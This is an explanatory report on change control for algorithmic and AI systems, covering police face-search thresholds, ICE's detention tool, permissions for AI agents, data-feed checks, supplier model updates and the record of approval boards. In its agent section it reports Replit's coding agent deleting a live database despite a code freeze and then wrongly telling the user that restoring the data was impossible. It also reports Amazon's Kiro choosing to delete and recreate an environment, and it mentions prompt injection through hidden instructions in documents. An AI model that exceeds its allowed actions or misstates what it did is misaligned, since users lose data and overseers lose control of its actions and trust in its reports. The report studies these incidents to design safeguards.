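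The same reasoning applies to a list of options. If ICE had sent its officers a memo on 5 June 2017 saying that they would never again receive a recommendation to release anyone, lawyers and members of Congress would have recognised it as a new detention policy. The software edit made the same change and, on Hausman's evidence, had a large effect. Hausman suggests that agencies should make such changes as openly as other policy changes.

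An agency can decide how to review a new setting by writing it as an instruction to staff. If the agency would need a senior official to sign that instruction, or would have to publish it, it should do the same for the setting. The benefits office's lower cut-off would become "open cases on people whom we now leave alone, about 2% of whom have committed fraud", an instruction few managers would send without asking anyone.

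A new algorithm may need a new threshold to keep the policy the same. The laboratory tested Cognitec's software at thresholds from 0.70 to 0.90, while the range reported for Idemia's was 3052 to 3981. An agency can approve error rates instead of a specific threshold. Technicians could then adjust the threshold after an update, provided that tests showed the error rates for each group were still within the approved limits.

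The risk that people will game a tool is a weak reason for secrecy in these two cases. Someone whose face appears on a security camera gains almost nothing from knowing that the threshold is 0.80, and a detained person can't exploit the fact that a tool never recommends release. It is sometimes necessary to keep secret how a tool weighs each answer, since people might adjust their answers if they knew.

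### Who should have been independent, and who should have been told?

Leaders with authority over the systems appear to have made both changes. The police chiefs' documents compared the reduction in bias with the loss of leads, so someone had assessed the effects. ICE routinely sent officers memos about major changes, although the public record doesn't show who approved the June 2017 edit or what analysis they saw. Both changes might have passed a change control policy that required only a recorded decision by someone in charge. Elected governments are also entitled to choose a stricter detention policy, or to give the police more leads and accept more errors.

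Showing that a change was approved is a good answer to the charge that somebody acted without permission, but it doesn't show whether the approver was independent of the people who wanted the change. UK police forces wanted more leads, and a council of their own chiefs had the authority to decide. ICE controlled both the tool and the officers who used it. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone in either organisation argued against the change, but neither arrangement guaranteed that someone would.

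It would be enough for an independent reviewer, whose performance isn't judged by leads or detentions, to examine the evidence and put an opinion on record before the change. The reviewer doesn't need a veto, because a regulator that could block every threshold would end up running part of the police service. In the UK, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner would have been a natural choice. But according to Biometric Update, the biometrics part of the role was vacant for almost a year until November 2025, and the camera part for longer. A rule requiring this review therefore needs to name a substitute.

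Agencies need to tell the people who can act on the information. For the face search, these include the ICO, the inspectorate and the lawyers of anyone the police arrest after a match. For the immigration tool, they include the immigration judges who review detention decisions. Evans and Koulish report that ICE kept the tool's results from the judges, the detained people and their lawyers. A judge who saw a recommendation to detain would give it much less weight if they knew that the tool couldn't recommend release.

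Advance notice matters most when a change removes a protection, as with banks' validation and AI companies' safety frameworks. The police were right to raise the threshold quickly once they knew about the bias. But if they had given the ICO a month's notice before lowering it again, with figures on how many of the lost leads had been correct, someone outside policing could have questioned the reversal.

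The delay would have given police fewer leads. At 25,000 searches a month, the rate the Home Office gave in 2025, the stricter setting would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match each month, some of them for violent crimes. Police could reduce that loss by keeping the lower threshold for a short list of serious offences during the notice period, with a second trained operator checking each result.

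## Who approves new permissions for AI agents?

ICE's tool could only recommend detention, and an officer still had to order it. An AI agent, in which a language model plans and carries out a task over several steps, can itself send an email, change a record or make a payment if its permissions allow. In an organisation, the best person to approve a new permission is usually whoever is responsible for the system or data that the agent will reach. But many agents inherit the access of the person who runs them, so nobody approves the agent's permissions separately.

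### What an agent's permissions consist of

An agent's permissions cover the accounts it uses, the tools it can operate, the data it can read, the actions it can take and the money it can spend. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), calls the range of actions an agent can take its action-space and treats this separately from autonomy, which is how far the agent chooses its own steps. For example, an agent that can only read files can't delete them, even if it plans all its own steps.

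A single permission can allow many actions. For example, a computer-use agent works through a screen, mouse and keyboard, so access to one computer may let it do anything a person could do there.

Adding a permission can matter more than replacing the model. Suppose an assistant at a benefits office drafts 500 letters a week, and 2% contain a serious error. Staff read every draft and catch nine in ten of these errors, so one bad letter goes out each week. A new model that made half as many errors would cut this to one every two weeks. Keeping the current model but giving the assistant permission to send letters unchecked would raise it to ten a week.

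The reviewer also has to consider a new permission together with all the agent's existing ones. An agent that can read claimants' files but can't send anything outside the office has no direct way to leak them. If it later gets permission to email outsiders, it could leak a file by mistake, or because a document it reads contains hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection.

A new model can also use an agent's existing permissions differently. NIST warned in an August 2026 blog post, *Back to the Future*, that agents with broad access may use unexpected tools or data and cause damage such as deleting whole datasets. A model upgrade is therefore a good time to check which tools and data the agent can already access.

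### A permission request, from task to expiry

Suppose a benefits office has an agent that answers questions about the progress of claims. The agent can read the claims database but not edit it, and the head of the helpline wants it to update addresses too. The request should name a specific task, such as entering new addresses from forms that claimants have signed. If the request only said "improve customer service", the reviewer couldn't tell what access the agent needed.

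The agent only needs permission to edit the address field on claims that have a signed form, so the database should block it from editing bank details or deleting claims. IMDA prefers fixed limits like these to instructions in a prompt, which an agent might not follow.

The head of the helpline shouldn't be the only approver, because the request came from the helpline. The person responsible for the claims database is a better choice. IMDA adds that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have. That is only an upper limit, since a manager who can delete claims has no reason to give that power to an agent that updates addresses.

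An agent shouldn't approve its own request for extra permissions. SpruceID, a digital identity company, suggested to NIST that these requests could go to a person or to another authorised agent. A second agent could quickly check whether a request fits the written policy, but a misleading document that fooled the first agent might also fool the second. It seems safer to require a person's approval before an agent can change records or send anything out.

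At Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's case studies, an agent handles about 60% of IT tickets without an engineer, including ordinary access requests. A reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. The agent isn't allowed to make "permission modifications", but the case study doesn't explain how these differ from access requests. Dayos classes access requests as fully reversible, but someone may have read a confidential file before their access is withdrawn.

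The permission should also expire, perhaps after 90 days, so that someone has to decide whether the agent still needs it. The agent should have its own account, because if it used the helpline manager's password, the log would list its address changes under the manager's name. Before the permission goes live, staff should try a few forbidden edits to confirm that the database blocks them.

The office needs fresh approval if a connected tool changes. Suppose the database supplier changes the tool that updates addresses so that it can also merge duplicate claimant records. The agent's list of tools looks the same, but the agent can now combine two people's files. IMDA lists tool modifications among the changes that should trigger a review.

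At Terminal 3, a data company in Hong Kong, the HR director gives an AI agent temporary permission to make payments before each monthly payroll run. The authorisation lists the employee records the agent can use, the limits on expenses and a maximum for the total bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. Because the authorisation covers only one cycle, nobody has to remember to withdraw it. The maximum is base pay plus a margin, so it can't catch small errors. If base pay were $500,000 and the margin 5%, the agent could overpay staff by up to $25,000 without exceeding the maximum.

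### Approving once or approving every action

An organisation can approve a permission once and let the agent use it freely, or require a person to approve each action. The weakness of approving once is that the approver has to decide before seeing what the agent will do. Whoever approved the address updates probably had ordinary house moves in mind, but the agent may also receive a form that a claimant's former partner filled in without the claimant's knowledge.

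A person who approves each action can catch a harmful one, but only if they keep reading the requests carefully. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 would cause harm, or about one per working week. At 30 seconds per request, the approver would spend 100 minutes a day on them. At three seconds, they would spend ten minutes but check very little. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it with attacks in which criminals send repeated login requests until someone presses "approve".

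A quick review can also miss some mistakes. An executive at the code review company CodeRabbit told Fortune (2026) that an AI assistant had written code that looked valid but rested on wrong assumptions about the company's systems, and that it would have taken down the company's database if released.

IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject an agent's proposals, because a low rate may mean they approve everything automatically. But in the example above, even a perfect approver would reject only 0.1% of requests, a rate that is hard to distinguish from that of someone who never looks. The office could learn more by adding a few obviously wrong requests each week and counting how many the approver rejects.

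Most organisations will need a mixture of the two. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, has these defaults, according to IMDA:

| Action | Default approval |
|---|---|
| Read a file | None |
| Edit a file | Once per session |
| Run a system command | Once, then permanent for that project or command |
| Fetch something from the network | Required |
| Use an external tool | Depends on rules to allow, ask or deny, with a trust check when a user first connects a tool server |

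Permission to edit a file expires after the session, while permission to run a command can be permanent. This seems odd, since some commands can delete files. Tencent partly addresses this by asking again if a command looks suspicious, even if the user has approved similar ones. It also explains complex commands in plain language, which helps users understand what they are approving.

A better rule is to base approval on how hard an action is to undo. The agent could read files and edit a test copy freely, but would need a person's approval to delete records, pay someone or write to the public. NIST also mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a whole plan at the start. This reduces interruptions, but the software must then stop the agent if it departs from the plan.

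### Replit's agent deletes a live database

Replit sells a service that builds apps from plain-language descriptions. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing its coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to proceed without his approval. Replit's software did not enforce these instructions, so the agent was still able to delete the database.

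The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he restored it himself. The app was only a demo but contained real data, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

Replit was using the same database for previews, testing and the live app, so an agent allowed to experiment was also allowed to delete live data. This design explains more than the agent's statement that it had "panicked", which press reports repeated. The statement is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything, and this one had just been wrong about the backup.

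Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He promised to refund Lemkin and investigate the incident, according to NDTV. Replit began separating test databases from live ones, and Masad said it was also working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code.

Separating the test and live databases was the right fix because it doesn't depend on the agent obeying instructions. Replit now states in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the live database. But when a user publishes an app, changes to the structure of the test database carry over to the live one, including deleted columns and tables. Users therefore also approve those changes when they publish, so they need to see a clear list of what they are about to delete.

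### Amazon's Kiro and a role with too much access

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, was disrupted for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". GeekWire summarised the newspaper's February 2026 report and Amazon's reply.

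Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can use). It said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* says the company also told the newspaper that by default Kiro requests authorisation before acting, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

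The newspaper reported a second incident involving Amazon's AI tools. Amazon denied that the incident affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. A person with the same access could indeed have deleted the environment, but an engineer doing it by hand would have had more chances to reconsider. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work without intervention and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon hasn't explained why Kiro's default request for authorisation didn't prevent the deletion.

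Amazon then introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to live systems. Before that, the AI tools reportedly had an operator's permissions without any such review, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The Stack pointed out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents. A colleague might reasonably trust an experienced engineer with a powerful role but not want an agent to use it unsupervised, so reviewers should check who or what will use the access.

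### What official guidance recommends

Most official guidance recommends narrow access for agents. IMDA's framework, announced in January in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), recommends giving agents the minimum access they need, usually for a limited time or a single session. It also recommends a central record of every agent and its permissions. Without one, an organisation could forget about an agent and leave its access in place.

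Cyber security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). According to an extract posted by Privacy Guides Community (2026), the guidance recommends never giving AI agents broad or unrestricted access and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

That second recommendation is stricter than much current practice. CISA acknowledges in its notice that organisations are increasingly using agents in mission-critical environments, and Terminal 3's agent runs a payroll. A company that already uses agents for more than low-risk tasks needs advice on limiting their access, and IMDA's framework is more useful for that.

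NIST's existing controls require organisations to approve and enforce limits on who can change a system, but its work on agents is at an earlier stage. In a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. They also asked how permissions should change when the agent gets a new tool, and whether a user is allowed to see everything the agent can piece together from several sources.

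The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's cyber security centre, the NCCoE, provides a summary of them on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and is still inviting comments. "SI" is the US government's new term for AI. NIST has not yet published practical instructions for approving an agent's access.

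Organisations can start by giving an agent too little access and add more as they learn what it needs. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, did this with coding agents. It first limited them to its own staff and lower-risk systems, and blocked connections to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools. It is now allowing approved connections one at a time, starting with the design program Figma. This approach is slower, and the agent sometimes won't be able to finish a job, but that is usually easier to fix than a deleted database.

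### When the user is the only approver

People who connect a personal agent to their own accounts have no separation of duties. They request the access, approve it and are probably the only ones who will check it. Many will decide in a few seconds because they want the agent to finish a task.

The access users grant may be much wider than the task requires. Someone who wants help planning a holiday may connect an email account that also holds bank statements, medical letters and years of messages from friends. Those friends haven't agreed to let an agent read their messages, and the user can't really agree for them.

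OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant controlled through chat apps such as Telegram, shows how much work this can leave to users. IMDA warns that OpenClaw was launched with limited security controls and permissive default settings, and advises organisations to keep it off devices with sensitive data and give it separate accounts. A company's IT department could follow that advice, but most people at home would struggle to.

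Shared passwords make the problem worse, because a shop or bank may not be able to tell whether an order came from the owner or from an agent logged in as the owner. NIST considers consumer agents harder to manage than workplace ones for this reason, and Booth and colleagues' project will start with workplaces. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, industry coalitions asked NIST for ways to authorise a specific task without giving an agent broad access or the user's main login details.

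Until such methods are common, the product's default settings determine much of what an approver would otherwise decide. An agent could start with read-only access, drop unused connections after 30 days and ask before it messages someone new. IMDA suggests letting users require approval for purchases above a chosen amount. Users also need a limit on total spending, because 20 mistaken orders could cost £1,000 even with a £50 limit on each purchase. For high-risk permissions, such as access to a bank account, a one-day delay would give the user time to reconsider, but it would inconvenience people who need to pay a bill the same day.

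Some users will also connect agents to accounts that belong to their employer. They are then approving access to data they have no authority to share, so the employer has to set the limits. The drug company MSD keeps each outside supplier's agents on that supplier's own platform by default, so an employee can't give them access to the rest of the company's systems with a single click.

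## How are changes to data sources and supplier models caught?

A new permission can change the data a model receives as well as what an agent may do. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, changed the permissions on one of its databases. Less than half an hour later, a file that fed its bot-detection model had doubled in size, and visitors to its customers' websites were seeing error pages. Nobody had proposed a change to the model, so model reviewers had no request to examine. An organisation can catch changes like this only by checking data as it arrives. It also has to keep checking any model it gets from a supplier, because that model can change while the organisation's own system stays the same.

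### Cloudflare's duplicate rows

Cloudflare's model scores how likely each request to a website is to come from a bot, and website owners can use the score to block bots. A "feature file" lists the traits the model uses. Cloudflare was rebuilding this file every five minutes and sending it to its whole network, because attackers change tactics quickly.

Cloudflare (2025) published its own account the same day. A database query built the file by asking for the columns of a certain table. The query didn't name a database, which hadn't mattered while it could see the table in only one. The permission change made a second, underlying copy visible, so the query returned duplicate columns. The software that read the file allowed at most 200 features, well above the 60 or so in use. The new file exceeded that limit and the software crashed. (Doubling 60 gives only 120, and Cloudflare doesn't explain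 how the file got past 200.)

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers deploy the permission change |
| 11:20 or 11:28 | Customers' traffic starts to fail (the account gives both times) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Staff reduce the damage by routing two services around the failing software |
| 13:37 | Staff, now confident that the file is the trigger, work on restoring an older version |
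| 14:24 | They stop the production of new files and test the old one |
| 14:30 | The old file reaches the whole network and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

Staff first suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing again, and Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, also happened to go down. The network fluctuated because engineers were updating the database in stages and only the updated parts returned duplicates, so the query, which ran every five minutes, could produce a good file or a bad one. The staged rollout made the fault harder to diagnose. It also did not protect the network, because each new file still went to every machine at once.

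Some customers were still on an older version of the software, which kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites that blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real visitors. For a benefits office, a silent failure like this is a bigger worry than a crash.

A reviewer could reasonably have approved the permission change, which was part of an effort to make database access more secure. The reviewer would have needed to know that a query elsewhere depended on the second copy being hidden from it to foresee the outage. The hospital whose surgical risk tool fed three other systems had a similar problem.

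Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, add more switches for turning features off everywhere, stop error reports from overloading its machines, and review how its software fails. Before it had finished this work, a second configuration change caused another outage on 5 December. That outage affected about 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes, according to InfoQ (2026).

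By May 2026, Cloudflare had built a tool that releases configuration changes gradually and reverses them if errors rise. If the software can't read a new file, it now keeps using the old one. If there is no old file, it lets traffic through without the check. These fixes address the fault, but in its follow-up the company blames a "failed rollout" of the bot-detection model, which sounds as if someone had released a new model. According to its original account, the company was rolling out database permissions.

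### Checks on incoming data

The limit of 200 features was a check that correctly detected a bad file, but the software responded by crashing. A check on data needs a safe response, which is usually to reject the new data, keep the last good version and alert someone. The old version also needs an expiry date, because a day-old tax record will do little harm but a six-month-old one could lead to a wrong decision.

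Four kinds of check cover most faults, and each has gaps. The examples below use the benefits office's tax feed.

| Check | A fault it would catch | A fault it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fields, with their types and units | The tax office renames the wages column | Monthly wages arrive in the column for weekly wages |
| Row counts and size limits | Every record arrives twice | The right number of records arrives with wrong values |
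| Comparison with the last good version | Wages change overnight for a third of claimants | Values drift by a tiny amount each day |
| Test of the data's distribution | The share of claimants with no recorded wages jumps from 5% to 20% | Wages are attached to the wrong people |

Limits should be close to normal values. Cloudflare's limit was more than three times the number of features in use, because it was meant to control memory use. A rule to hold any file whose length changed by more than 10% would have stopped the bad file before it left the system that built it, but would also have held some legitimate updates until someone approved them.

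Tight limits cause false alarms. If the benefits office checks 50 fields a day and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, staff will get one about every two days. They may start to ignore the alerts, as Knight Capital's staff ignored 97 emails. So only checks on data that could seriously affect decisions should block an update. Results from the other checks can go into a weekly report.

### The population stability index

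Lenders often use the population stability index (PSI) to test whether the people applying for credit still resemble those on whom they built a model. They divide people into groups, such as income bands, and compare each group's old and new share:

PSI = sum over groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose half of the benefits office's claims used to come from households of one or two people, and that share rises to 60%.

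| Household size | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new ÷ old) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two people | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.182 | 0.018 |
| Three or more | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |

The index is about 0.04. Neither product can be negative, so a rise in one group can't cancel out a fall in another.

By a rule of thumb from credit scoring, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and more than 0.25 a substantial one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) cites Yurdakul and Naranjo, who argue for replacing these levels and showed that the right warning level depends on sample size and the number of groups.

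With two groups and 10,000 claims in each sample, chance alone would push the index above about 0.0008 only one time in twenty. The shift to 60/40 produces an index about 50 times that level, yet it counts as no substantial change under the convention. With ten groups and 100 claims in each sample, chance alone would produce an average index of roughly 0.18, so the office would get regular warnings even when nothing had changed.

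With enough data, almost any difference will be statistically significant, even one too small to matter. The office should set its warning level according to how far the data can move before the tool's decisions change noticeably. It can estimate this by altering old claims and running them through the tool again.

The index also misses several kinds of fault. If every record arrives twice, each group's share stays the same and the index is zero. It is also zero if a faulty program gives each claimant someone else's wages, because the overall distribution of wages hasn't changed. It barely reacts to changes in small groups. If the share of claimants with no tax record doubles from 1% to 2%, the index is only about 0.007. It also doesn't show whether claimants with the same income are now more or less likely to commit fraud.

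### Fixed versions, moving names and retirement dates

A customer of an AI company usually specifies a model by name in each request. Some names refer to a fixed version, such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, and using one is called pinning. In principle, the model then changes only when the customer edits the name, and that edit can go through ordinary change control.

Other names always point to the newest version. Google's *Continuing to bring you our latest models* introduced names such as `gemini-flash-latest` and promised two weeks' notice by email before the model behind them changes. Such names are convenient for experiments but a poor choice for a system that makes decisions about people, because two weeks is very little time to validate a new model.

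Fixed model names can be hard to tell from automatically updated ones. The name `gemini-2.0-flash` looks fixed, but Google listed it as an automatically updated name for `gemini-2.0-flash-001`. Even the name of a general release may not stay fixed. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, eight weeks after releasing the older model. Google announced the switch in its changelog the same day.

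Pinning postpones changes but doesn't prevent them, because suppliers retire old models to free computing capacity for new ones.

| Supplier | Usual minimum notice | What happens to requests for the old model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Model deprecations* | 60 days for publicly released models | They fail |
| OpenAI | 6 months for general releases, 3 months for specialised versions, as little as 2 weeks for previews | They fail, though some customers may be able to pay for continued access |
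| Google, "latest" names | 2 weeks | A newer model answers |

There are exceptions. OpenAI can retire a model faster for safety or compliance reasons. It also gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in October 2026, perhaps because it classes them differently from current general releases. Customers who use Claude through some other companies' cloud services must follow those companies' retirement dates instead of Anthropic's.

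For a tool like the benefits office's, a failed request is safer than an automatic switch to another model, because staff will notice immediately that the tool has stopped. A shop might prefer the switch, since a slightly different chatbot is better for its business than none. Suppliers could let each customer choose. Many services already return the name of the model that answered, so customers can log it and raise an alarm when it changes.

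That alarm won't help if the supplier changes what it provides under the same name. In August 2026, a customer on Google's developer forum asked, *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?* The customer had kept the same settings since April, but the model had begun to rate similar audio clips less consistently. One complaint is weak evidence that Google changed anything, but the customer had no way to find out except to ask.

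### Measuring what an update changes

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early attempt to measure such changes. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that the share of generated code that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%. The paper's first draft also reported that accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

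The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that neither result showed a loss of ability. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the raw text from running, and the test didn't check whether the code itself was correct. The other test used only prime numbers. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was really checking whether the numbers were prime. The critics were right about ability, but the new formatting would still have broken any program that ran GPT-4's raw output.

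The study compared two openly different versions, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out, but people often cite the study as evidence of secret updates. For example, *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes the fall from 52% to 10% as happening without any version change.

Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 language model services from 10 companies for unannounced changes. Before a language model writes a word or part of one, it assigns a probability to each option, and some services reveal the highest of these. The researchers sent each service the letter "x" every hour for more than four months, then looked for sudden shifts in the probabilities. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 services, and none on the 19 that OpenAI ran. Of the four companies they describe contacting, two didn't reply and two declined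 to share details, though one of those said it made changes regularly.

This method would cost about $0.14 a year for one model at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the reachable services on a large marketplace revealed the probabilities it needs. It also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, or a harmless change from a harmful one, so it is best used as an alarm that prompts fuller tests.

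*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which tested how chatbots respond to users with delusional ideas, reports a larger shift in behaviour. When other testers tried GPT-5 in August 2025, it showed about ten times as many harmful behaviours as helpful ones. In October, under the same name, it showed more helpful behaviours than harmful ones. The comparison used only 14 opening prompts, and a model graded the answers. GPT-4o's results stayed about the same between the two dates, so a difference in the testers' methods is a less likely explanation.

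The best recent evidence on announced updates comes from Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*. Using fixed prompts, they had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama grade from 0 to 3 how well a passage answered a search query. They counted a grade as correct if it matched a human's.

Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini lowered accuracy from 55.8% to 35.6% on one set of queries and from 60.3% to 38.7% on another. When the prompt instead broke the task into questions, the same upgrade raised accuracy on both sets. A customer therefore can't tell from a supplier's published scores whether a new model will do better with their own prompt.

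The average can also hide changes in individual answers. With the first prompt, 28.0% of answers went from right to wrong when GPT-5 Mini replaced the older model. Yu and colleagues describe this as over a quarter of the older model's correct answers, but their accuracy figures are consistent only if the 28.0% is a share of all answers. In that case, GPT-5 Mini would have given wrong answers to nearly half of the questions the older model got right.

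They also tested the change from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, which Google later made automatic. Only 2.3% of answers went from right to wrong, and slightly more went from wrong to right. Google's switch was probably harmless for this task, though an office that made 10,000 such judgements would still have about 230 new errors to find.

Some of those 230 might not be due to the update, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends first measuring this noise by comparing a model with itself. Kaplan notes that Chen and colleagues found that a single version disagreed with itself 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. Those figures come from other tasks, but they suggest a 2.3% change needs careful interpretation.

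Kaplan also found that a test can miss a change if it uses the wrong settings. He trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal until 90% of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Customers should therefore retest a new model at every reasoning setting they use.

### When the customer can't refuse

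When a customer can't stop a supplier's model update, the most useful preparation is a set of saved inputs from real work, with the answers the organisation wants. Staff can run the old and new models on these inputs during the notice period and examine every answer that changes. They need to save the old model's answers before the supplier retires it, because they can't reproduce them afterwards.

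Chishti and colleagues suggest writing down what the model must do, grouping the tests by risk and adopting an update only if each group meets its own pass mark. A coding assistant, for example, might have to write database code that passes its tests at least 95% of the time and structured files that are always in the correct format. Separate pass marks stop good results on easy tasks from hiding a failure on an important one. But the trial used only 25 prompts, and a model that breaks the format 3% of the time would pass 25 tests without an error nearly half the time. An office that needs a low error rate has to run hundreds of tests.

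The tests should be stored outside the supplier's systems. OpenAI scheduled its own evaluation service to close on 30 November 2026, so customers who kept their tests there had to move them. Suppliers are also removing some settings that customers used to keep answers consistent, so testers may have to run each question several times. For example, Anthropic has removed "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are, from its newest interface.

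The same tests can detect unannounced changes. Suppose an office sends 200 saved questions every night, and about 5 answers usually change. If 20 change one night, chance is very unlikely to explain it, and staff can send new cases to a person while they investigate.

Sixty days' notice may still be too short, because the benefits office can compare two models' answers in a week but may need months of investigations to learn which answers were correct. It could negotiate a longer notice period in its contract, though a small customer has little bargaining power. Even a bank, which has to manage the risk of models it buys as well as those it builds, can't make a supplier run an old model forever.

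An organisation can avoid forced updates by running an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own servers. Renting the same model from another company doesn't give this protection. Of the 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected, 34 were in open-weight models. An organisation that runs its own model would have to pay for the hardware, fix security problems and accept that the model may be weaker than the best commercial ones.

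Keeping the old model also lets software send it the cases that an update is predicted to handle worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested ways to predict those cases. No single warning sign worked best for every task and update, and the method needs access to the models' internal calculations, so it doesn't suit most commercial services.

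If the new model fails the office's tests and the supplier is about to withdraw the old one, the office can change the prompt or the cut-off and test again, or switch to another supplier's model that it has already tested. If neither works in time, it has to turn the tool off and have staff choose which claims to investigate, which is possible only if enough of them still know how.

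## Does review catch bad changes, and what does it cost?

Review catches some bad changes, but there is little evidence on how many. In surveys of software teams, those that needed approval from an outside board released more slowly and had no fewer failures. Studies of code review find that it mostly makes code easier to maintain. AI now writes most new code at some large companies, so people have much more to review, and companies are handing some of the reviewing to AI too.

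### Approval boards in the DORA surveys

The most cited evidence comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme, now part of Google, that surveys software professionals. DORA judges a team by respondents' own estimates of how often the team releases changes, how long a finished change takes to reach users, how quickly the team recovers from a failure, and what share of its changes fail.

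*Accelerate* (2018), a book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, used the surveys from 2014 to 2017. Approval by an outside manager or board correlated with slower, less frequent releases and slower recovery, but not with the share of changes that failed, according to a passage quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*. Teams that relied on review by colleagues and teams with no approval process performed better, but the book reported these two groups together. The result doesn't show that colleagues catch more mistakes than boards do, because both might catch few, with boards taking longer.

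DORA's annual report *Accelerate* (2019), which shares the book's title, examined the question again. In a passage that the software company Redgate quotes, the researchers found "no evidence" that more formal approval was associated with fewer failures. More approvals were associated with larger, less frequent releases and more failures. The finding covered approval by a senior employee as well as by a board, according to Cambridge Network's *Latest Accelerate State of DevOps report demonstrates growing performance improvements*. New Relic notes that the report drew on answers from more than 31,000 people, but that total covers six years of surveys, so the 2019 results are based on far fewer.

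The research company Forrester separately reached a similar result in *The New Change Management*. Sending every change to a board did not correlate with better availability, business results or failure rates. This finding applies only to boards that receive every change, and a board that sees only the riskiest tenth might do better.

None of these surveys can show that boards cause the poor results. Companies sometimes set up a board after a run of failed releases, as Octopus Deploy acknowledges, so the failures may have led to the board. Teams also differ in other ways. In 2019, the best performers had failure rates below 15%, against 46–60% for the worst, according to *State Of Dev Ops Report*, a summary on the programmer Martin Fowler's website. Better tests and newer systems probably explain much of this gap.

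The lack of a correlation could even hide a benefit. Suppose 10% of changes fail at each of two companies, but one company makes riskier changes. Without its review board, 20% of them would fail. A survey would show the same failure rate at both companies, even though the board halved failures at one.

Part of the 2019 result may also come from how respondents count failures. If 2% of changes are faulty and a team releases each one separately, 2% of its releases fail. If the team instead releases 20 changes at once after each fortnightly board meeting, about 33% of its releases will contain at least one faulty change. A respondent who counts failed releases will then report a much higher failure rate, even if the same share of changes is faulty. Bundling still does harm, because engineers have to work out which of the 20 changes caused the failure.

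The UK's Financial Conduct Authority also questioned boards because, at the financial firms it reviewed, they approved over 90% of major changes, and some rejected none in 2019, according to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. An approval rate is weak evidence of whether a board catches bad changes. Suppose 10 of 200 proposals are faulty and a board rejects 16. It would catch all 10 if it chose well and about one if it chose at random, but its approval rate would be 92% in both cases. People may also fix weak proposals before the meeting because they expect questions. A board that rejects nothing for a year should at least be able to point to changes it sent back.

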